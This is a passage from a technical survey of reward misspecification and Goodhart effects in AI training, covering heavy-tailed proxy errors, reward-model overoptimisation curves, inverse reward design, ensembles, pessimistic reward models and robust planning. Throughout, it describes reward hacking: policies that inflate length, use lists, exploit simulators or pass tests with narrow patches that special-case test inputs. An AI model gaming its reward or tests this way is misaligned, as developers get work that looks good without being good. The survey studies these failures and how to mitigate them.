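Even when the errors are pure noise, the result of strong selection depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. In one of their models of optimisation, a system keeps only the options that score at least t. They ask what happens to the average V of those options as t rises.

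A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Normal distributions have light tails. If the true value V and the error X are both standard normal and add up to 10, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 0 and 10, so a very high score is good evidence of a high true value. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, an error of 10 or more occurs once in 1,000 cases, while a standard normal V of 5 or more occurs about three times in 10 million. Nearly every very high score then comes from a large error.

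With this heavy-tailed error and a standard normal V, a threshold of 4 keeps about 3 per cent of the options, and their average true value is about 1.1. The average falls to 0.1 at a threshold of 30 and 0.01 at 300, so a developer would do better to select mildly. With a normal error of standard deviation 1, the average true value at a threshold of 30 would be about 15.

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both outcomes. In both theorems V has a finite mean, and V and X are independent. The average V of the selected options falls back to the average over all options as t goes to infinity if two more conditions hold:

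- X is *subexponential*, which means that the probability that the sum of two independent errors exceeds x approaches twice the probability that one error does. This condition is slightly stronger than heavy tails.
- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X, so that tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p greater than 1.

They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the developer ends up no worse off than if she had not selected at all.

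The opposite theorem says that the average V of the selected options grows without bound if P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows and V has no upper limit. Normal errors satisfy the first condition. Exponential errors fall between the two theorems. If P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ and V is standard normal, the average V of the selected options approaches 1 as t grows. A uniform error bound is the most favourable case, since any option that scores at least t is then worth at least t − ε.

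The tails also determine how large a conservative margin has to be. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of several equally good options and wants a margin that covers the winner's overestimate 95 per cent of the time. With standard normal errors, she needs a margin of about 3.3 for 100 options and 5.3 for a million. With the 1/x³ errors, she needs about 12 for 100 options and about 270 for a million. She may not be able to tell which case she is in from a few hundred graded answers, because the answers that distinguish the two are rare.

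*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. Normally distributed discrepancies produce only a very weak Goodhart effect. If the discrepancy has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that the size and direction of the error are unrelated to how good an option is. A higher V then always makes the threshold easier to reach, so selection can never push the average V below its starting level, although real selection can. The good outcome also depends heavily on independence, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. V is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly 0 otherwise. The proxy is therefore unbiased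 at every true value, has light-tailed errors and is perfectly accurate about the best options. Yet a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from a large V, so almost all the selected options have true values of at most 1. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average at 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because a higher V still helps a little between −1 and 1. With the same error distribution at every value of V, the gain would have grown without limit, so making the proxy more accurate about the best and worst options has removed that gain.

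Kwa and colleagues also looked at the scores of two public reward models. On text written by a language model, the scores of the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, were roughly normal. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the test gives no information on whether the errors are independent of quality. (The same paper shows that a penalty on KL divergence does not remove the danger from heavy tails.)

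### Features left out of the reward

Errors often depend on quality because the things people want compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this without noise. A state of the world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each one. The proxy rewards only J of them, with J < L. A constraint limits which states are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. The agent raises the proxy step by step to its highest possible value or, if there is none, without limit.

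Their example is a website that recommends content. The attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each (invented values), for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls. If no attribute can fall below 0, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the others at 0, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

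Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum, because the agent can raise a rewarded attribute by lowering an omitted one further. They also give conditions under which the loss of utility can be arbitrarily large. The main condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The main condition can be met if each attribute yields less and less extra utility, relative to the extra resources it requires, as it grows. The agent then gives up increasingly valuable amounts of the omitted attributes for less and less valuable gains in the rewarded ones.

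An interval around the weights in the proxy would not help here. If the developer has not thought of well-being, its weight is 0 in all her candidate rewards, and a specification gap remains however precisely she measures the rest.

The model assumes strong competition and unlimited optimisation. In real projects, some improvements help several attributes at once, as when a proper bug fix makes a program both more reliable and easier to maintain. Until such opportunities run out, raising the proxy can also raise the omitted attributes. The theorem concerns what happens after that, and it gives no estimate of how soon the decline begins.

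Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the agent must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so a suitable proxy matches true utility and optimisation is safe. However, the developer then needs a way to protect attributes she has not listed. In the second, she keeps revising the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources needed to increase them. Each round improves true utility, provided that the agent moves slowly relative to her revisions and does not waste resources. If the agent can waste resources, it could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one, and in the worst case the developer would do best to switch the agent off immediately.

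A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give some credit to an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the terminal goal. In its main example, reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward M but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy gives the agent an average reward of M/20 for staying at the instrumental goal, the agent gets more reward by never moving on to the terminal goal.

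### Measured curves of overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as optimisation pressure increases. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

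The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The change in the gold score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly, and returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, so it passed a real test of prediction.

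Larger proxy models gave higher peak gold scores, and β shrank smoothly as proxy size increased. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger policy did not overoptimise more. Both policies reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

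KL divergence is hard to use for deciding when to stop at the peak. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so the two methods need different limits. Gao and colleagues also warn that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects to explain why the gold score rises and then falls as the proxy is optimised. If the proxy's error is normal noise independent of the gold reward, the paper shows that a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each gain in proxy score is real, as in the shrinkage formula. This fraction is always positive, so such noise can slow the rise of the gold score but cannot make it fall. The paper therefore attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops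 tracking the gold reward on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and go on rewarding length after it has stopped improving quality.

Kwa and colleagues agree that independent, light-tailed errors cannot explain the fall. They think the most likely cause is that errors and quality are not independent, because the answers the proxy overrates most may also have features that people dislike. They also say the reward models in the 2022 experiment may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the public ones they tested.

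Such curves are a limited guide to when it is safe to stop optimising. In the experiment, the gold model stood in for people, so the results leave out any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, did about equally well, so the data do not establish that the logarithmic form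 is correct. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

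## Learning a distribution over possible rewards

To shrink a score by the right amount, a developer needs probabilities for what the true reward might be. She can estimate some of them from the proxy reward she wrote, by asking which true rewards would have led her to write it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this. It treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments she had in mind, without assuming that it is correct in others.

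*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. The robot does well on test maps of grass and dirt, but later it meets lava, which her reward does not mention. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive into the lava. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's test maps, so her choice of reward is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

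### From a written reward to a posterior

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each run of the robot by a list of features φ, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The reward of the run is a weighted sum, w · φ. The designer has true weights w\* in mind and writes down proxy weights w̃. Let φ̃ be the average features of the runs that the robot would make on the training map if it followed w̃. The probability that she writes w̃ is then proportional to

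exp(β × w\* · φ̃).

The designer is likely to pick a proxy if it leads to behaviour on the training map that is good by the true reward. β measures her skill. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks one that works well on that map.

Bayes' rule turns this around. Given the proxy, the probability that the true weights are w is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w),

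where P(w) is the prior probability and Z(w) adds up exp(β × w · φ̃′) over every proxy she could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate reward that gives an extra point to every run would look more probable simply because all its totals are higher.

No run on the training map touches lava, so the lava count is 0 in φ̃ and in every φ̃′, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. The posterior for the grass weight is narrow, because a wrong value would have sent the robot along worse routes during Alice's tests. An error band of constant width cannot reproduce this difference between the parts of the reward that the training map tested and those it did not.

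In the toy coding case, the narrow patch corresponds to the lava. If the developer chose her tests with only full fixes and empty submissions in mind, her choice gives no evidence about narrow patches. The posterior can reflect this lack of evidence only if some feature distinguishes a narrow patch from a full fix.

Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead approximate it, either by sampling a limited number of proxies or by using the formula from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations. In the second approach, the robot works out how it would behave on the training map under w̃, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert, and infers the reward from them.

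### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which the robot moves in four directions. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map is 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They compared the share of runs on the test map in which their robot entered lava with the share for a robot that followed the proxy literally.

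In the easier versions, the robot has a ready-made indicator for each type of terrain. One version tests for side effects by keeping the lava indicator at 0 throughout training. Another tests for reward hacking with two sensors that agree throughout training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The proxy may rely on the sensor that reads lava as the target, but a reward that relies on the other sensor would have worked just as well in training, so the posterior gives both rewards the same probability. A cautious robot then goes to the target on which both sensors agree. Inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava in these versions and did much better than following the proxy literally.

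The harder versions have no lava indicator. Each square gives the robot 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava exists. When she fits a linear reward directly to these raw observations, the value it gives lava is arbitrary. Many linear rewards fit the three known terrains equally well but differ on lava, so the posterior is wide there. The results were essentially as good as with indicators.

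Every method does much worse when the designer instead trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attaches the rewards to the labels. The classifier is fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target, which attracts the literal robot. The inference also becomes harder because it is limited to rewards that are linear in the 50 numbers, while the behaviour it must explain depends on labels that are not linear in them.

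These tests used a very small world and an artificial designer, so no person wrote a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxy at random in the versions with indicators and set the intended values themselves in the others.

### Acting on the posterior

If the robot chooses the run with the highest expected reward, the width of the posterior makes no difference. The average of w · φ over all candidate weights equals the average weights times φ, so the robot behaves as if it were certain of the mean reward. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10 (invented numbers). Its mean is 0, which is higher than the −0.2 for grass, so the robot would cross lava to avoid the grass. The width would matter if the robot could ask Alice about lava first, because her answer could change its route.

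Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case among samples. They draw a set of weights from the posterior, score each run by its lowest reward under any of those weights, and choose the run with the highest score. With 20 draws from the range above, the lowest lava weight is on average about −9, and the robot makes a long detour. More draws make the robot even more cautious, so the number of draws sets the size of the conservative margin.

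The minimum can apply once to the whole run or separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious, because a different sample can give the lowest reward on each square. It was much more robust in their comparison. They think this is because each sample needs to give a low reward to only one type of terrain, whereas a minimum over the whole run needs a single sample that gives low rewards to all of them. They chose the step-by-step version after trying the alternatives on the side-effect and hacking tasks, so their main results on those tasks may slightly overstate how well it works.

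Worst-case planning is awkwardly sensitive to where each reward has its zero. Suppose there are two sampled rewards. Run A earns 5 under the first and 1 under the second, while run B earns 2 under both. The worst case is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot picks B. Now add 3 to every run's score under the second reward. B still scores 1 more than A under that reward, and the designer's wishes haven't changed. But A now earns 5 and 4 while B earns 2 and 5, so the worst case is 4 for A and 2 for B, and the robot picks A.

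Adding a constant to a sampled reward doesn't affect a choice based on expected reward, because it raises the average of every run equally. It can change the choice in worst-case planning, so the developer has to choose a reference point that scores the same under every sampled reward. If she sets B to zero under every sampled reward, the robot picks A only if A scores higher than B under all of them. Setting A to zero favours A in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references: the starting state, which makes an uncertain robot tend to stay where it is; the average features of its behaviour in training; and a measure of how much reward the map offers overall. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps still had routes much like the training ones. The researchers expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

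Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A robot that avoids anything unfamiliar avoids a pot of gold as well as lava, and the researchers expected the main use of the posterior to be asking the designer further questions. The prior must also give some weight to a reward close to the true one. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no linear reward would come close. Finally, the observation model assumes that the designer's mistakes are unsystematic, so it does not fit a designer who regularly forgets the same kind of hazard.

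### Ensembles of reward models

Nobody can list the features of a language model's answer or solve the planning problem that computing the posterior requires, so developers have used a cruder substitute, an *ensemble* of reward models trained on the same task. They treat the reward as known when the models give similar scores, and mark the answer down when the scores differ.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

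- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Suppose five models score one answer 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, because one faulty model gave it a 6. Using the lowest score instead favours the second answer, 1.5 to 1. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also favours the second answer, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 4, which reduces its penalised score to 0, while the second answer's stays at 1.5.

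Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people, and a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. The five proxies in an ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

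With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the final gold score was about 30 per cent higher for ensembles than the average for single models. With the noisy labels, the gain was about 75 per cent. There was no overoptimisation under the lowest-score and variance rules, but it still occurred under the mean rule when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, however, the lowest-score and variance rules only reduced overoptimisation unless they were combined with a small penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy, which stopped it. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

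With noisy labels, the variance among the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. Without the penalty, training evidently moved the policy towards answers on which the models disagreed.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. For an answer whose reward r has a probability distribution, the pessimistic score is

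−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β is now the weight of the KL penalty in training and E is the average over the distribution. As β grows, the score approaches the mean. As β shrinks to 0, it approaches the lowest possible reward. Expanding the formula gives the mean minus variance/(2β), plus further terms, and dropping those terms leaves the variance penalty. That is exact if the reward is normally distributed, but can be far off if it isn't. For the scores 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 with β = 1, the full formula gives 1.22. The variance penalty gives 0, lower than any of the five models does, because variance counts an unusually high score against an answer just as much as an unusually low one.

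### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. With the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they built two kinds of ensemble. The members of a *finetune ensemble* start from the same pretrained copy, and the members of a *pretrain ensemble* start from different ones.

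Human comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores for each prompt. If ensemble members use different zero points, their lowest or median score has no meaning. To address this before combining scores, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8. But two models from different pretrained copies disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time, and reinforcement learning made their rankings diverge further. Combining such models helps. In best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by the mean score of a pretrain ensemble beat the starting policy's 90 per cent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model, compared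 with 87.3 per cent for a finetune ensemble and 85.3 per cent for a single model. How the scores were combined mattered less than how diverse the members were. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller models on this task.

That larger judge had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found reward hacking in more reinforcement learning runs when they used a different judge, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons.

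Every member of the ensemble also rewarded five habits, so the ensemble gave no protection against them. The share of answers in list form rose to roughly 50 per cent in a policy trained to be helpful, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summarisation policies trained on human preferences doubled the length of their summaries and copied much longer passages from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

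Each member's error on an answer is b + eᵢ, where b is common to all the members and the eᵢ are independent noise with variance s². With k members, the error of the mean score is b plus noise of variance s²/k. The expected variance among the members is s²(k − 1)/k, which does not depend on b. Adding members therefore averages out the individual errors but does not reduce b or help detect it. If all five models wrongly score an answer 6, then the mean, the lowest score, the variance-penalised score and the formula of Hahami and colleagues all give 6.

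Training makes shared errors more likely to matter, because a policy can move to answers where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well for inputs near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses less compute by putting three output heads on a single network. This design reduced overoptimisation compared with one ordinary reward model, but it may be more exposed to shared errors because any error in the part of the network below the heads affects all three.

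### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that directly measure how far an answer is from the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n sampling. A small network learns to predict the output of a frozen network built from the reward model's internal features. Its predictions tend to be worse on unfamiliar kinds of answers, so the method lowers an answer's score when the prediction error is large. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and one reward model, the method resisted reward hacking better than the alternatives. A version without the reward model's features gained little or nothing from extra samples, which suggests that the measure of unfamiliarity has to reflect what the reward model responds to.

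A derivation in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows how such a penalty can follow from an explicit error bound. Suppose the reward is linear in the features h of an answer, and the learned weights are wrong by a vector Δ. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features across the fine-tuning data, and assume that ΔᵀΣΔ is at most B. (If the features average zero, this limits the mean squared error on those data.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error on any single answer is then at most

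√B × √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h).

Subtracting this amount gives a score that never overestimates the reward. Suppose a common feature has a standard deviation of 1 in the data and a rare feature, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer with a value of 3 on the common feature loses 3√B, while one with the same value on the rare feature loses 30√B.

Turning a limit on average error into a limit on the error of every answer requires assumptions. The assumption here is that the true and learned rewards are both linear in known features. Two answers with the same features therefore get the same score and the same penalty, even if one is a full fix and the other a narrow patch.

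Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to biases in the comparisons. If raters tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model can give length the wrong weight even though length is a familiar feature. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to remove such biases while training the reward model. Their model builds each score from a few non-negative hidden factors, and they use this sparsity to suppress spurious correlations with length or style. They report substantially less overoptimisation than with strong alternatives.

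### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, examines what a good fit to the comparisons guarantees once a policy optimises the fitted reward. One response is to search for answers that the reward model may overrate and to lower their scores in advance.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method they call PET. It starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimise

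(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of a reference policy's answers) + c × (prediction loss on the human comparisons).

In each round, the method runs best-of-n sampling on the current reward model, with n = 64 in the standard set-up. It then lowers the chosen answer's score relative to the reference policy's answer, while the loss term keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons. An answer keeps a high score only if lowering that score would make the model predict the comparisons less accurately. This resembles the loop Langlois sketched in 2018, with human comparisons in place of exactly graded demonstrations. Unlike a penalty on ensemble disagreement, the method can lower a score that every member of an ensemble would have given. But it cannot undo a bias in the comparisons. If raters preferred longer answers, for example, lowering those answers' scores would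 make the model's predictions less accurate.

Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other candidate reward, provided that the true reward is among the candidates and the comparisons cover the answers that best-of-n with the other reward would select. The bound on this loss shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, but its constant is large. For example, if rewards lie between −3 and 3, their coverage coefficient is 1, and the logarithmic term for the complexity of the reward class is 10 (an invented, low value), 100,000 comparisons guarantee a loss of at most about 5.4. Two policies can differ by at most 6 in this case. The theorem supports the method's design, but a developer could not use it to set a margin.

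The experiments used Reddit summaries and models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged each summary against one written by a person. The table shows the share of comparisons that the policy won after reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward almost ruined the policy, while training on the pessimistic reward gave the best result in the table. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward did well even though it moved far from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 114 against about 10 for the penalised runs. PET made the KL penalty unnecessary here but hardly improved the summaries, scoring only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward with the penalty.

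In best-of-n sampling with 16 samples, responses chosen using the pessimistic reward won 38.2 per cent of comparisons, against 28.4 per cent for the ordinary reward. With 128 samples the gap was smaller, at 36.8 against 34.2 per cent, because results with the ordinary reward were still improving. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3 against 95.0 for the best alternative. These scores came from the model that had labelled the training data, so they count as the true reward for that task.

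Caution during training on a fixed dataset may not last when training continues. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, in reasoning models, more conservative offline training can increase reward hacking when the model later trains online on its own answers. The rewards came from an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter models. The paper's form of caution keeps the policy close to a reference and does not change the reward model, so the result does not directly contradict PET. Still, developers should test a cautious method over the whole planned course of training, including any later online stage.

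### Discounting by uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two sources of doubt. One is σₘ, the standard deviation across five estimates of an action's long-run value. The other is σₕ, the standard deviation across the rewards given by three annotators. With the settings in the paper, the agent picks the action with the highest

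(mean estimated value) / (1 + σₘ + σₕ).

An action worth 4 with a total uncertainty of 1 scores 2, so the agent prefers an action certain to be worth 3. As with worst-case planning, the zero point matters. An action worth −4 with an uncertainty of 3 scores −1, which beats an action certain to be worth −2, so uncertainty raises the score when the value is negative. Singha's proofs that the score falls as uncertainty rises assume a positive value.

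The main tests use grids of up to 10 by 10 squares. The agent receives 10 for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 for each step, and receives 4 for visiting a trap square, although the true reward penalises traps. On the largest grid, the agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6 per cent fewer than the roughly 4,290 visits under DQN, a standard method. Three methods that are conservative in other ways did no better than DQN.

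The agent has to reach the goal as well as avoid traps, and its results on reaching the goal are weak. Its mean reward on the largest grid was 1.23 per episode. An agent that always reached the goal within the 80-step limit would get at least 2 from the goal and step penalties alone, and the traps this agent visited would have added to that, so it must have missed the goal in many episodes. On the smallest grid, Singha reports an observed return of 9.1, a true return of −4.0 and a gap between them of 3.2, but the two returns differ by 13.1.

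The annotators were also simulated, and one was programmed to be noisier at the traps, with a standard deviation of 1.0 there and 0.2 elsewhere, so the signal σₕ marked the traps by construction. Singha explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the two uncertainties. A trap that all three annotators rated confidently and wrongly would violate this assumption. The result without annotators is better evidence, because discounting by σₘ alone cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4 on the smallest grid. Discounting by σₕ as well brought them close to 0, while measuring both uncertainties without discounting left them at 13.5.

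Singha also tried the method on two simulated walking robots. On the two-legged one, standard methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110, about the same as a reference policy trained with a penalty on jerky movement. Singha attributes the higher returns to exploits of the simulator. The discounting agent's return could mean that it walked steadily, but it could also mean that it learned less.

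## Planning for the worst case within a stated limit

A developer may be able to say which truths are possible without knowing how probable each one is. She can then work out the lowest return that each policy could earn over the whole set, and choose the policy whose lowest return is highest:

maximise, over policies π, the minimum of J(π) over all truths in the set.

If the real situation is in the set, the chosen policy earns at least its worst-case reward over that set, and no other policy guarantees more. "Inverse Reward Design" used the same rule when it scored each run by its lowest reward under the sampled candidate reward functions. The general theory developed around a different kind of error, in which the planner knows the reward but not exactly what each action will do.

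### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state after each action. Engineers usually estimate these probabilities from data, and Nilim and El Ghaoui warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) that the best policy may be very sensitive to them. Their paper and Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) therefore replace each estimate with a set of possible probabilities and plan for the worst case in that set.

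In ordinary planning, the value v(s) of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. The robust version takes the least favourable average:

v(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × min over p of Σ p(s′) × v(s′)],

where p ranges over the set of next-state probabilities for that state and action. It amounts to a game against an imagined opponent, "nature", who picks the probabilities that hurt the planner most. The planner starts with a guess at v, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats until the values settle.

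Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter account of this work, shows how to choose the size of the set from data. The set contains every success probability whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies is below a cut-off determined by the desired confidence level. If an action has succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, the lowest success probability in the set at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.83, using the usual large-sample approximation. With 9,000 successes in 10,000 trials, it would be about 0.894. Planning this way increases the computation by a factor of only about log(N/δ) for a task of N steps solved to accuracy δ.

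The recursion is fast because it can find the worst case separately for each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) calls uncertainty sets that allow this *rectangular* and distinguishes two kinds. In one, the errors can vary independently for each state and action. In the other, they can vary independently between states, but the errors for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

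A small example from the same notes shows the difference. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and a second action does the reverse. Suppose p is between 0.4 and 0.9 (an invented range). Always taking the first action guarantees the good state with probability 0.4, while tossing a fair coin between the two actions guarantees 0.5, whatever p is. But if the uncertainty set lets the two actions' probabilities vary independently, the worst case pairs 0.4 for the first action with 0.1 for the second. The coin toss then appears to guarantee only 0.25, so the planner always takes the first action and gets a guarantee of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

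A set that keeps the connection within each state avoids this loss, but connections between states are harder to keep. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, the two rectangular kinds are the only ones that work with this sort of recursion. A robot's designer may know that one worn motor causes all the errors, so they rise and fall together. A rectangular set cannot represent this connection between states and allows the worst error in every state at once, which makes the plan more cautious than the designer's knowledge requires.

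Uncertain rewards are easier to handle if the planner knows the transition probabilities. For a fixed reward, the return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the lowest return over any set of rewards is a concave function of the occupancy measure. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so a planner who keeps improving the worst case by small changes ends up at the policy with the highest worst-case return, even if the set of rewards is not rectangular.

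Worst-case planning does not change the developer's choice of policy if she uses the simplest set of rewards, in which each reward can independently be wrong by up to ε. The worst case subtracts ε from the reward at every step, which lowers every policy's return by ε/(1 − γ) and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. She would therefore choose the same policy by maximising the proxy. Her choice changes only if the possible errors are larger for some behaviour than for other behaviour, or if the set limits how errors combine.

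### The angle between two rewards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a set of the second type. They measure a proxy's error by the angle between the parts of the proxy and true rewards that lie along permitted directions, which is the angle used in the proof that almost every proxy is hackable. An angle of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it at every step doesn't change the angle.

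The toy coding case shows how the angle affects training. Suppose one unreliable test fails a full fix one time in ten but never fails the narrow patch, which special-cases the test's inputs. The average proxy reward is now 0.9 for a full fix, 1 for the narrow patch and 0 for doing nothing. The true rewards are still 1, 0.3 and 0. A policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so the policies form a triangle with one option at each corner. Subtracting each reward's average from its three values gives (0.57, −0.13, −0.43) for the true reward and (0.27, 0.37, −0.63) for the proxy. The angle between them is about 48 degrees.

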